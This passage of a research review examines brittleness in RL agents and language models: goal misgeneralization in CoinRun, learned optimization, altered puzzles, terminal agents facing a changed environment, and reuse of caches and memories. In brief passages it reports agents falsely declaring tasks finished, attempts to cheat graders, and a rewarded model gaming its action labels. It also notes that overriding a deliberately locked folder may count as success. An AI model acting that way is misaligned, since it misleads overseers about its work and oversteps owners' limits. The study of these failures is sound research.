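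An agent could apply this rule only if it knew that a change had occurred and how large it was. In a separate paper, Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, had DreamerV3 detect changes from its own prediction errors. At each reading $t$, the detector calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is how far the error lies above its recent average, in standard deviations. It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 8. If the error jumps to 2.5 standard deviations above average and stays there, each reading adds 2 and the alarm comes on the fifth. A slow drift in the error doesn't trigger it, because the average drifts too.

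When gravity doubled, the detector detected the change within 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. In separate runs, an agent that discarded its old data at the moment of the change averaged 459 in the later part of the test, compared with 256 for an agent that kept everything. Replacing the model with an untrained one led to a similar later score (441), but the agent did much worse at first while the new model was learning. After a milder increase in gravity, however, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. All these runs used the same walking task and the same pretrained agent.

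Yang and colleagues tried to decide whether to keep or discard data by measuring how strongly the walker's joints responded to commands. When applied to the recorded runs, their method detected within one episode that motor strength had halved in all five cases, but it chose the better option in only three.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a well-known case in which the agents, unlike those in the LoCA test, had not experienced the change. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The layout varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level,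 where there was no reward.

The agents' behaviour alone doesn't show whether they had stored a means, getting to the end, as if it were the goal. A network that simply moves right and jumps over obstacles would behave in much the same way without having any goal. The network might also respond to the wall at the end of the level, or barely register the coin, since it never needed to find it.

Another of their experiments is a better example of agents pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training had more chests than keys, so picking up every key was always worthwhile. When the experimenters supplied more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. A stored value for picking up a key would produce this behaviour, because it records that keys lead to reward but not that this is true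 only while chests remain. A simple habit of approaching keys would also produce it.

The CoinRun agents failed partly out of ignorance. Their training was equally consistent with a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end, so even a perfect reasoner with the same experience would have been unsure which was rewarded. But an unsure reasoner could usually have covered both possibilities with little extra effort by taking the coin on the way to the end, so running past a coin within easy reach looks like brittleness as well.

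Langosco and colleagues reduced this failure by making the training more varied. When they placed the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often in the test. The changed levels gave the agents the information they had lacked, but someone had to know in advance that the coin's position might change.

### Does a trained network only look answers up?

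The CoinRun results can be read as showing that a trained network is a large collection of stored reactions. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training can also produce a network that searches for an answer each time, and they described when this is likely.

In simplified form, suppose training has a total effort $P$ to spend. It can spend an amount $x$ on building a general search procedure and divide the rest among $N$ kinds of situation, working out a good response to each. The quality of the agent's behaviour in each situation is then

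$$f(x) + \frac{P-x}{N},$$

where $f(x)$ is what the search contributes. Precomputed responses become less attractive as $N$ grows, because each situation gets a smaller share of the effort, while the search procedure serves all of them.

For example, let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = 2\sqrt{x}$. With one kind of situation, the best split is 1 unit for search and 99 for the stored response, which gives a quality of 101. With ten kinds, it is best to use all 100 units for search, which gives a quality of 20, compared with 10 for precomputing alone.

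Hubinger and colleagues add that a search procedure can be much more compact than the stored responses it replaces, so training that favours simple networks may also favour search. Pressure for speed favours stored responses instead, because a search takes time whenever the agent uses it. The argument also assumes that training can find a search procedure, which is an empirical question.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a procedure inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was model-free in that its designers gave it no separate model or search program, but its network had three layers that each processed the board three times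 before every move.

Bush and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from the numbers a network computes internally. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto it, and from which side. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had evidently computed much of the answer itself. The combined predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes.

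The routes also changed as the network computed. In some examples, it began with a short route that couldn't work because the agent couldn't get behind the box, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans predicted its later behaviour more accurately the longer it computed, whereas a table of stored moves would not improve with extra time.

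To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by taking the long route. For comparison, they used patterns from untrained probes instead.

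| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probe | Box's route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The plans therefore influenced what the agent did, although the researchers could redirect the agent itself more reliably than the boxes.

Bush and colleagues also made walls appear during a level, blocking the obvious route for a box. In their examples, the agent still formed a plan, and it also did so when a wall disappeared and opened a better route. They chose these examples from levels they had built by hand and give no overall success rate, so we can't tell how often the agent adapts. But the examples are hard to explain if the agent only repeats a stored route.

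The result fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument, because Sokoban layouts vary so much that no single reaction solves them all, whereas running right solved every training level in CoinRun. But the two games differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the argument properly. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but left open whether agents learn to plan more generally.

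The Sokoban agent can respond to a new wall because its input at every step is the whole board, including the walls. The rules of the game are stored in its weights, so if they changed to make boxes slide until they hit something, its search would presumably keep producing plans for boxes that stop after one square. None of the experiments tested this.

### When a world model meets a new colour

A world model is a learned model of an environment. A typical one has an encoder, which turns an image into a compact internal description, and a predictor, which estimates how an action will change that description. A planner uses the predictor to test sequences of actions and picks the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal.

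*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent world models, LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM, on Push-T, a task in which the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The experimenters changed the colour, size or shape of objects without retraining the models. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
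| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM lost about half its success rate or more after every change, and PLDM lost more than half after all but one. DINO-WM often changed little, but it had less to lose. (On another test, with conditions like those in training, the three models succeeded 94%, 78% and 92% of the time, so this test seems to have been harder even before anything changed.)

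The changes in background colour are the most informative because they leave the physics, the goal and the right actions the same, whereas a new size or shape can alter how objects touch and move. The image still shows where everything is, so an agent that worked out the scene afresh could push the block as before. This failure therefore fits the definition of brittleness better than the CoinRun result does. Most likely, the encoder described the recoloured scene wrongly, so the planner searched for actions from a starting point that didn't match the real one.

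Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor predictor of whether a plan would succeed. Errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A detector like Yang's might therefore detect that conditions have changed but not which plans are unreliable.

All these agents planned with something they had worked out earlier. A world model is also a stored response, learned from past experience. The theorems on world models imply that an agent needs something like one to cope with a wide range of changes or goals, but they don't guarantee that the model stays up to date. When an agent plans, the risk is therefore that its model is out of date, rather than its stored choice of action.

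Planning with a model instead of reusing stored answers is often worthwhile, because correcting one prediction can fix a planner's choices everywhere. But one wrong prediction can also spoil every plan that depends on it, including plans for situations the agent has never met. Most practical agents also store more than a model. MuZero keeps values, DreamerV2 keeps a policy, and both learn from records of past experience, so correcting the model may leave outdated answers elsewhere.

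## Tests of language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Language models learn from text that includes many famous puzzles and their solutions. When a model solves one of these puzzles, we can't tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. Researchers can test this by changing the puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong. Luchins's water jar experiments worked in a similar way, except that he gave people the practice problems himself, so he knew exactly what they had practiced.

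### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models could already do. They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the particular problem and $w$ is the set of conditions, which people usually leave unstated. This $w$ corresponds to the $c$ that the driver left out of her key.

In one task, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so counting goes from 8 to 10. The sum of 27 and 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because seven and five make twelve, which is one nine with three left over. The method of adding and carrying is the same in both bases, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well in either. A model that has mostly learned particular sums should do worse in base 9.

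Other tasks involved a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with retuned strings. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, did consistently and substantially worse under the new rules. But on most tasks the models still did better than chance, so they seem to have learned some general skill along with procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

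A model might also fail because it misunderstands the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore asked simple questions that test only understanding, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). If a model answers these correctly but still gets the sums wrong, it probably understood the rule. Lack of skill is harder to rule out, because the model was trained on far fewer base-9 sums than base-10 sums and may just be bad at them.

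### Puzzles made easy

Making the altered puzzle easier than the original helps with this problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes 97 well-known puzzles and an easy version of each, made with as few edits as possible.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by zero or three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both fall to zero, so their starting numbers must differ by a multiple of three. No two of these numbers do. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

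On the full set, GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles but only 19.6% of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% to 74.2%. (GPT-4o answers more or less directly, while o3 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning first.)

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a third version, which kept the logic of the easy one but changed the wording and setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch clubs. If a model solves the reworded version but fails the easy one, it can evidently handle the logic, and something about the familiar wording causes the failure.

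| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the reworded version, by about 11 percentage points on average. That gain is a fair estimate of how much resemblance to the original hurt the models, although rewording may also have made some problems clearer. Resemblance explains only part of the failure, since the models still got 38% of the reworded problems wrong on average. They probably lacked the ability to solve many of those.

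A model can also reach a correct answer by following a stored method. When o1 answered the easy chameleon puzzle, it went through the argument about multiples of three, found that this argument no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that the answer was yes. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off. Human markers found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave nearly the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. GPT-4o carried over such material in 76 solutions.

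### Reading the change and overriding it

A model that fails because of familiar wording may have missed the change, or read it and then ignored it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these two failures. One example alters the classic puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model identified the condition, judged that it made the problem too trivial, reinterpreted it as "temporarily infertile" and gave the familiar solution.

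Jang and colleagues altered 84 mathematics problems in ways that changed the answer, and wrote 80 easy variants of known puzzles. A separate language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judged whether the solver had understood the new condition. The researchers calculated accuracy using only the attempts that passed this check.

On 34 problems adapted from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right in 59% of these attempts, and the corresponding reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in 49%. On 50 problems from another collection, the figures were 56% and 48%. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that training a model to reason makes it more likely to reuse familiar solutions. The reasoning model passed the check at least as often as the ordinary one, so misreading is unlikely to explain its lower scores. Lack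 of ability still could, because the altered problems were also difficult.

Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a model's solution with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a reasoning model went wrong, its paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution as it continued. Accuracy hardly fell until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. Extra thinking may therefore not help a model that is using the wrong method. The chess players who kept looking at the squares for the smothered mate had a similar problem.

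In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking reliably improved the results but did not close the gap.

### Riddles without a trick

The models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) tested nine models, including several from 2026, on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions with no trick. For example, the answer to the riddle "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?" is "a piano". In the altered version, the thing has keys and can open locks, so the answer could be a locksmith but not a piano.

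The models answered each question ten times, with extended reasoning switched off. On average they got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. They had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered versions. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 240.

The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the results of a separate memory test, in which each model saw the first 40% of a riddle's words and had to reproduce the rest exactly.

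| Model | Riddles | Altered versions | Riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success on the altered version by 0.76, which would lower an even chance to about 43%. This result is a correlation, but it links the errors to memory more directly than the other tests do. Good recall doesn't always lead to these errors, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered versions correctly.

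Fascendini and colleagues gave the same questions to 100 people, who showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the altered versions. The experimenters excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the participants had no stored answer to misuse. The results are therefore weak evidence that people are more flexible than the models. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart, and the chess experiments suggest that many of them would fail too.

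Each of these controls rules out some explanations of a failure but not others.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a simple question about the new rule | Misunderstanding the rule | Lack of practice with it |
| Reword the altered problem | Lack of ability | Whether the model overlooked the change or ignored it |
| Count only attempts that show understanding of the change | Misreading | Lack of ability |
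| Test whether the model can recite the original | A failure unrelated to memory | Whether memory caused the failure |

Some of the failures have become rarer. Newer models and reasoning models generally had a smaller drop on Malek and colleagues' easy puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only a small drop on the riddles. But Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the altered riddles than any other model tested, including much weaker ones.

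*MedEinst* (2026) altered medical case descriptions so that the familiar diagnosis was wrong. It likewise found that more capable models were not reliably more robust, and that robustness had no meaningful relationship to model size. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the better models on the ordinary cases, but its "bias trap rate" was 60.9%, higher than that of some less capable models. None of these studies tested a 2026 model with extended reasoning switched on, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains in the newest systems.

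### Breaking an assumption behind a working solution

The question in an altered puzzle contains the change, but in practical work an agent often has to discover that something has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* using terminal agents, which are language models that operate a computer by typing commands and reading the output.

Suppose an agent has to produce a file, and its usual solution saves the file in a folder called /workspace. The solution assumes that the agent can write to this folder, though the instructions don't say so. The experimenters then make the folder read-only without changing the instructions or the grader, a program that checks the finished work. The old solution now fails, but the agent can still complete the task, for example by restoring write access first.

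In symbols, a task consists of instructions $I$, an environment $E$ and a grader $G$. The changed task $(I, E', G)$ differs only in the environment. If $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{novel}}$ are an agent's success rates on the original and changed tasks, then

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

is its adaptation gap.

A random change to a computer might not affect the solution to a task, or might make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore started from solutions that worked. They had GPT-5.5 attempt each task eight times, list the assumptions behind its solutions, and design changes that would make one of those assumptions false. GPT-5.5 also built each changed environment and wrote a new solution for it.

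They kept a changed task only if the new solution passed, the old one failed, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one of eight fresh attempts. They also rejected a task if any successful attempt showed no sign of adapting or if any attempt tried to cheat the grader. These checks make the tasks much better evidence of brittleness than most field studies of animals, because a capable agent could find out about the change and still reach the goal.

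### How much performance fell

Seven models attempted each task five times, with up to 32 turns per attempt. Average success across the models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% on 118 pairs from TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2. The next table covers the Endless Terminals tasks. Its last two columns show the share of attempts on changed tasks in which the agent repeated an approach that had already failed, and the share in which it declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step.

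| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Repeated a failed approach | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 21% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 31% |

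Models that do better on the original tasks do not always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the changes but 12 points lower after them. GPT-5.5 did only about as well as Kimi-2.6 on the changed tasks, even though GPT-5.5 was used to check that those tasks were solvable.

The adaptation gap can mislead when models differ in ability, because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi-2.6's success rate fell from 73.8% to 61.4%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 21.1% to 6.9%. The gaps are similar, at about 12 and 14 points, but Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost about two thirds.

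### Noticing a change and acting on it

The weaker agents usually encountered the change, since at least 90% of each model's attempts in all three sets of tasks used the part of the environment that had changed. Singh and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 read the attempts on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and judge how far each agent got in dealing with the change.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 identified the cause in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. GPT-5.5 therefore worked around nearly all the problems it recognized, compared with about three in five for Grok-4.20.

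GPT-5.4-mini responded differently to the same obstacle in two attempts at one task. It had to start a server in the background, which it normally did with the nohup command. The changed environment blocked nohup, but the server could start without it. In one attempt, the agent read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the other, it kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

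Some changes cause no error message. In another task, agents had to count the lines in log files that contained words such as "ERROR". The changed files stored the same text in a different encoding, with an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini found the counts of zero suspicious, examined the bytes, decoded the files and got the right totals. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest agents, was also suspicious, but it repeated similar searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

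A stored response in a tool can also mislead an agent. One task was to restore lost edits to a website with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git normally stops when two edits conflict and waits for a decision, but the experimenters had it reuse an earlier decision to keep an old biography. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 saw the notice that Git had done this and read the old text. It retrieved the updated biography in one attempt, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and saved the wrong version.

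Finding the cause seems to matter even among agents that change their approach. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it identified the cause before revising its strategy, and 68% of the time when it revised without identifying the cause. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis produced the extra success, because changes that are easier to diagnose are probably also easier to work around.

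GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the models themselves and how much from the reasoning settings.

### What telling the agent about the change does

In another version of the test, the instructions stated what had changed but not how to respond. On the Endless Terminals tasks, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, or very roughly 22 of the 31 points, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models.

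Those nine points probably reflect mainly the extra work that the changed tasks require. Some may also reflect brittleness, because an agent can read a warning and ignore it, as happened with the infertile rabbits. The 22 points reflect both brittleness and the effort of discovering the change without a warning. Even an agent with no stored strategy would have to make that effort, but an agent is brittle if it keeps using its old approach after seeing the evidence. Repeating a failed command is the clearest sign of brittleness, although an agent might do so because it can't find another approach.

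The study therefore doesn't prove that a stored strategy caused each failure. An agent that tries to save a file in /workspace may be recalling a routine, or it may be reasoning from the sensible assumption that such folders are usually writable. Malek and colleagues were able to compare an altered puzzle with a reworded one. A comparable control for terminal agents would put the same obstacle in an unfamiliar task, where the agent has no usual solution to recall.

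GPT-5.5's role in the study creates other problems. The changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which may put it at a disadvantage, but the study included only tasks that it could sometimes solve, which favours it. It also labelled the stages of adaptation and rated how plausible the changes were, giving 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Each task contained a single curated change, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use or how they cope with several changes at once.

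A high score also isn't evidence that an agent adapts safely. In the read-only example, restoring write access counts as a successful adaptation, but in a real company somebody may have locked the folder on purpose. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish whether an agent behaves safely.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning longer between commands, which might help agents diagnose problems, narrowed the adaptation gap more for GPT-5.4-mini than for GPT-OSS-120B. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but on the original tasks only from 85.4% to 94.5%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% on the changed tasks, but it also gained 9 points on the originals, so its gap narrowed only slightly.

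Kimi-2.6's success on changed tasks rose from 65.5% with no extended reasoning to 72.7% at low effort and 74.7% at medium, then fell to 70.8% at high. Its adaptation gap was smallest at low effort and largest at high effort. More reasoning can help an agent adapt, but the benefit depends on the model and doesn't always increase with effort.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train agents to adapt, using Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters, and GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the more successful attempts.

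The researchers trained one version of the model on 8,000 ordinary tasks, another on 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed forms of 4,000 others, and a third on both the ordinary and changed forms of 4,000 tasks. They tested all three on Endless Terminals tasks that none had trained on. They calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success kept |
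|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, and predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| The same tasks, ordinary and changed | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training raised the model's success on changed tasks from 7.1% to 11.1%, but success on the original tasks rose more, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The last column divides success on changed tasks by success on the originals. This ratio was about a fifth both before and after ordinary training, so by this measure the model got no better or worse at coping with the changes.

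Adding changed environments to training cut the gap to 28.6 points and more than doubled success on the changed tasks, with almost no loss on the originals. The training and test changes came from the same automated process, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of change that process makes. On TB-Lite, a separate set of tasks, success on the changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%, or to 5.0% when the model had trained on the same tasks in both forms. A 14-billion-parameter model's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 24.6% to 35.5% when its training included both forms.

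ECHO trains a model to predict what its commands will make the terminal print while it learns to complete the tasks. The model never trained on a changed environment, yet it did almost as well on the changed tasks as the models that had trained on one. This fits the theorems that link flexible behaviour to knowledge of what actions cause. However, ECHO also produced the highest success on the original tasks, so part of the gain may come from greater general skill.

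Singh and colleagues then asked the model to label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction at test time raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% for the model that had seen tasks in both forms. Training a new model with the instruction raised success to 37.9% and reduced the gap to 26.4 points.

Rewarding the model for particular kinds of action worked less well. One scheme gave it extra credit for trying new fixes after it labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on the changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model learned to label its commands as diagnosis much more often without getting better at finding what was wrong.

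## Studies of plans and memories that language-model agents reuse

Nobody can delete a single outdated answer from a language model's weights, but engineers also give agents stores of earlier answers, plans or notes outside the weights. A program can date, check or delete each entry separately, though it is hard to know which entries a change affects.

### Answers matched by meaning

Many people ask a language model the same question in different words. A semantic cache saves money by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the cache finds the stored question most similar to the new one and reuses its answer if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the cache passes the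 question to the language model.

A low threshold saves more calls but lets through more false matches. In the tests in *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024), a threshold of 0.8 out of a maximum of 1 worked best. The cache answered up to 68.8% of questions, and more than 97% of its matches were right. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that at 0.70, about 10% of matches between Quora questions would give a wrong answer. *MeanCache* (2024) reports a test with 700 questions that had no equivalent in the store. GPTCache, an open-source cache, still gave stored answers to 233 of them, and the newer MeanCache system to 89.

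These results conflict less than they seem to because the 97% is a share of matches, while 233 out of 700 is a share of the questions that needed a new answer. If nearly all questions repeat earlier ones, a cache can get 97% of its matches right and still mishandle a third of the questions that need a new answer.

No similarity threshold removes all of these errors. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that the cache compares two questions, but reuse is correct only if the stored answer fits the new question. Suppose the store has an answer to "What is the quickest way to the office?" The condition "without using the old bridge" changes the answer but adds only a few words. The question with that condition may therefore score as more similar to the stored question than "How do I get to work fastest?", which means the same as the original. Any threshold that accepts the rewording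 then also accepts the question with the added condition.

A cache can return a stale answer even when a new question perfectly matches a stored one. For example, a bridge may have closed since the answer was stored, but the question would be worded the same way. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) mentions a cache called FreshCache that limits the risk of staleness, and another that lets its operator set an acceptable rate of wrong answers. Some statistical methods can guarantee a maximum error rate, but distribution shift can undo the guarantee if the questions in use no longer resemble those used to set the threshold for reusing an answer.

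### Plans with blanks to fill in

An agent can avoid some of these errors by storing the steps that led to an answer instead of the answer itself. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes AgentReuse, a program that does this for phone assistants. In the paper's example, a user asks to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow. GPT-4 took about 25 seconds to produce a seven-step plan: work out the date, look up the weather, flights and trains, compare prices, check the user's schedule, and recommend a trip.

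Suppose the next request is for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai tomorrow. AgentReuse handles it as follows.

1. A small language model classifies the request as a booking and picks out its parameters: tomorrow, Changsha and Shanghai.
2. The program removes the parameters, which leaves "Book a ticket from to". It compares this with earlier booking requests that it has stripped in the same way.
3. If the best similarity is at least 0.75, it takes the stored plan, fills in the new parameters and carries out the steps.
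4. If nothing is similar enough, or the request fits no known category, the large model makes a new plan.

An answer cache that matched the two requests would have offered tickets between the wrong cities. The stored plan also tells the agent to look up prices each time, so a change in prices can't make it stale. The successor representation has the same advantage when rewards change, because it stores rewards separately. A plan can still go stale if, say, a booking service changes how it works. The published algorithm adds plans to the store but never removes any.

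Li and colleagues tested AgentReuse on about 2,650 real requests. When it reused a plan, it was right to do so 99.3% of the time, and it found 95.1% of the opportunities for reuse. They calculate that planning for all the requests would take 23.4 hours without reuse and 1.6 hours with it, a saving of 93%. (The calculation treats each wrong match as if the agent had planned afresh, so it leaves out the cost of acting on the wrong plan.)

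These figures look good partly because the requests were repetitive. The published rates imply that about 98% of the requests could reuse an earlier plan and only about 54 needed a new one. AgentReuse wrongly reused a plan for about 17 of those 54, or nearly a third. Li and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the requests assistants receive are identical or similar to others. If only that share could reuse a plan, AgentReuse could save at most about 30% of planning time.

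They also ran 20 requests five times each, both with a stored plan and with a new one, and compared the responses. The two matched in 93 of the 100 tests. The other seven may not all be errors, because an agent that makes a new plan each time can give different answers to the same request.

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to longer tasks, such as answering questions about company accounts. A small model reduces each task to a keyword, and the system reuses a stored plan only if the keyword matches exactly. A small model then adapts the plan to the task. Over five sets of tasks, the system cut costs by 50% and waiting time by 27% on average, while keeping about 97% of the accuracy of planning everything with a large model. Matching whole requests by similarity caused many false matches, partly because the names of people and companies influenced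 the score more than the type of task did.

### News that undermines an old memory

Assistants that talk to the same person for months also keep notes about that person's life. Suppose a user says she cycles to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. She never says she has stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't plan next week's commute around her bike. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict, because the later message undermines the earlier memory without contradicting it outright.

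They used a language model to write 400 such conflicts, which experts reviewed and edited. Each conflict appears within a series of conversations about other things, up to 150,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, usually a word or less). In some scenarios, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the new fact affects the old one, as the broken leg affects cycling.

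Three tests of each conflict give 1,200 questions in all:

- **Direct question.** Does the user still cycle to work? A good answer recognizes that the old information no longer holds.
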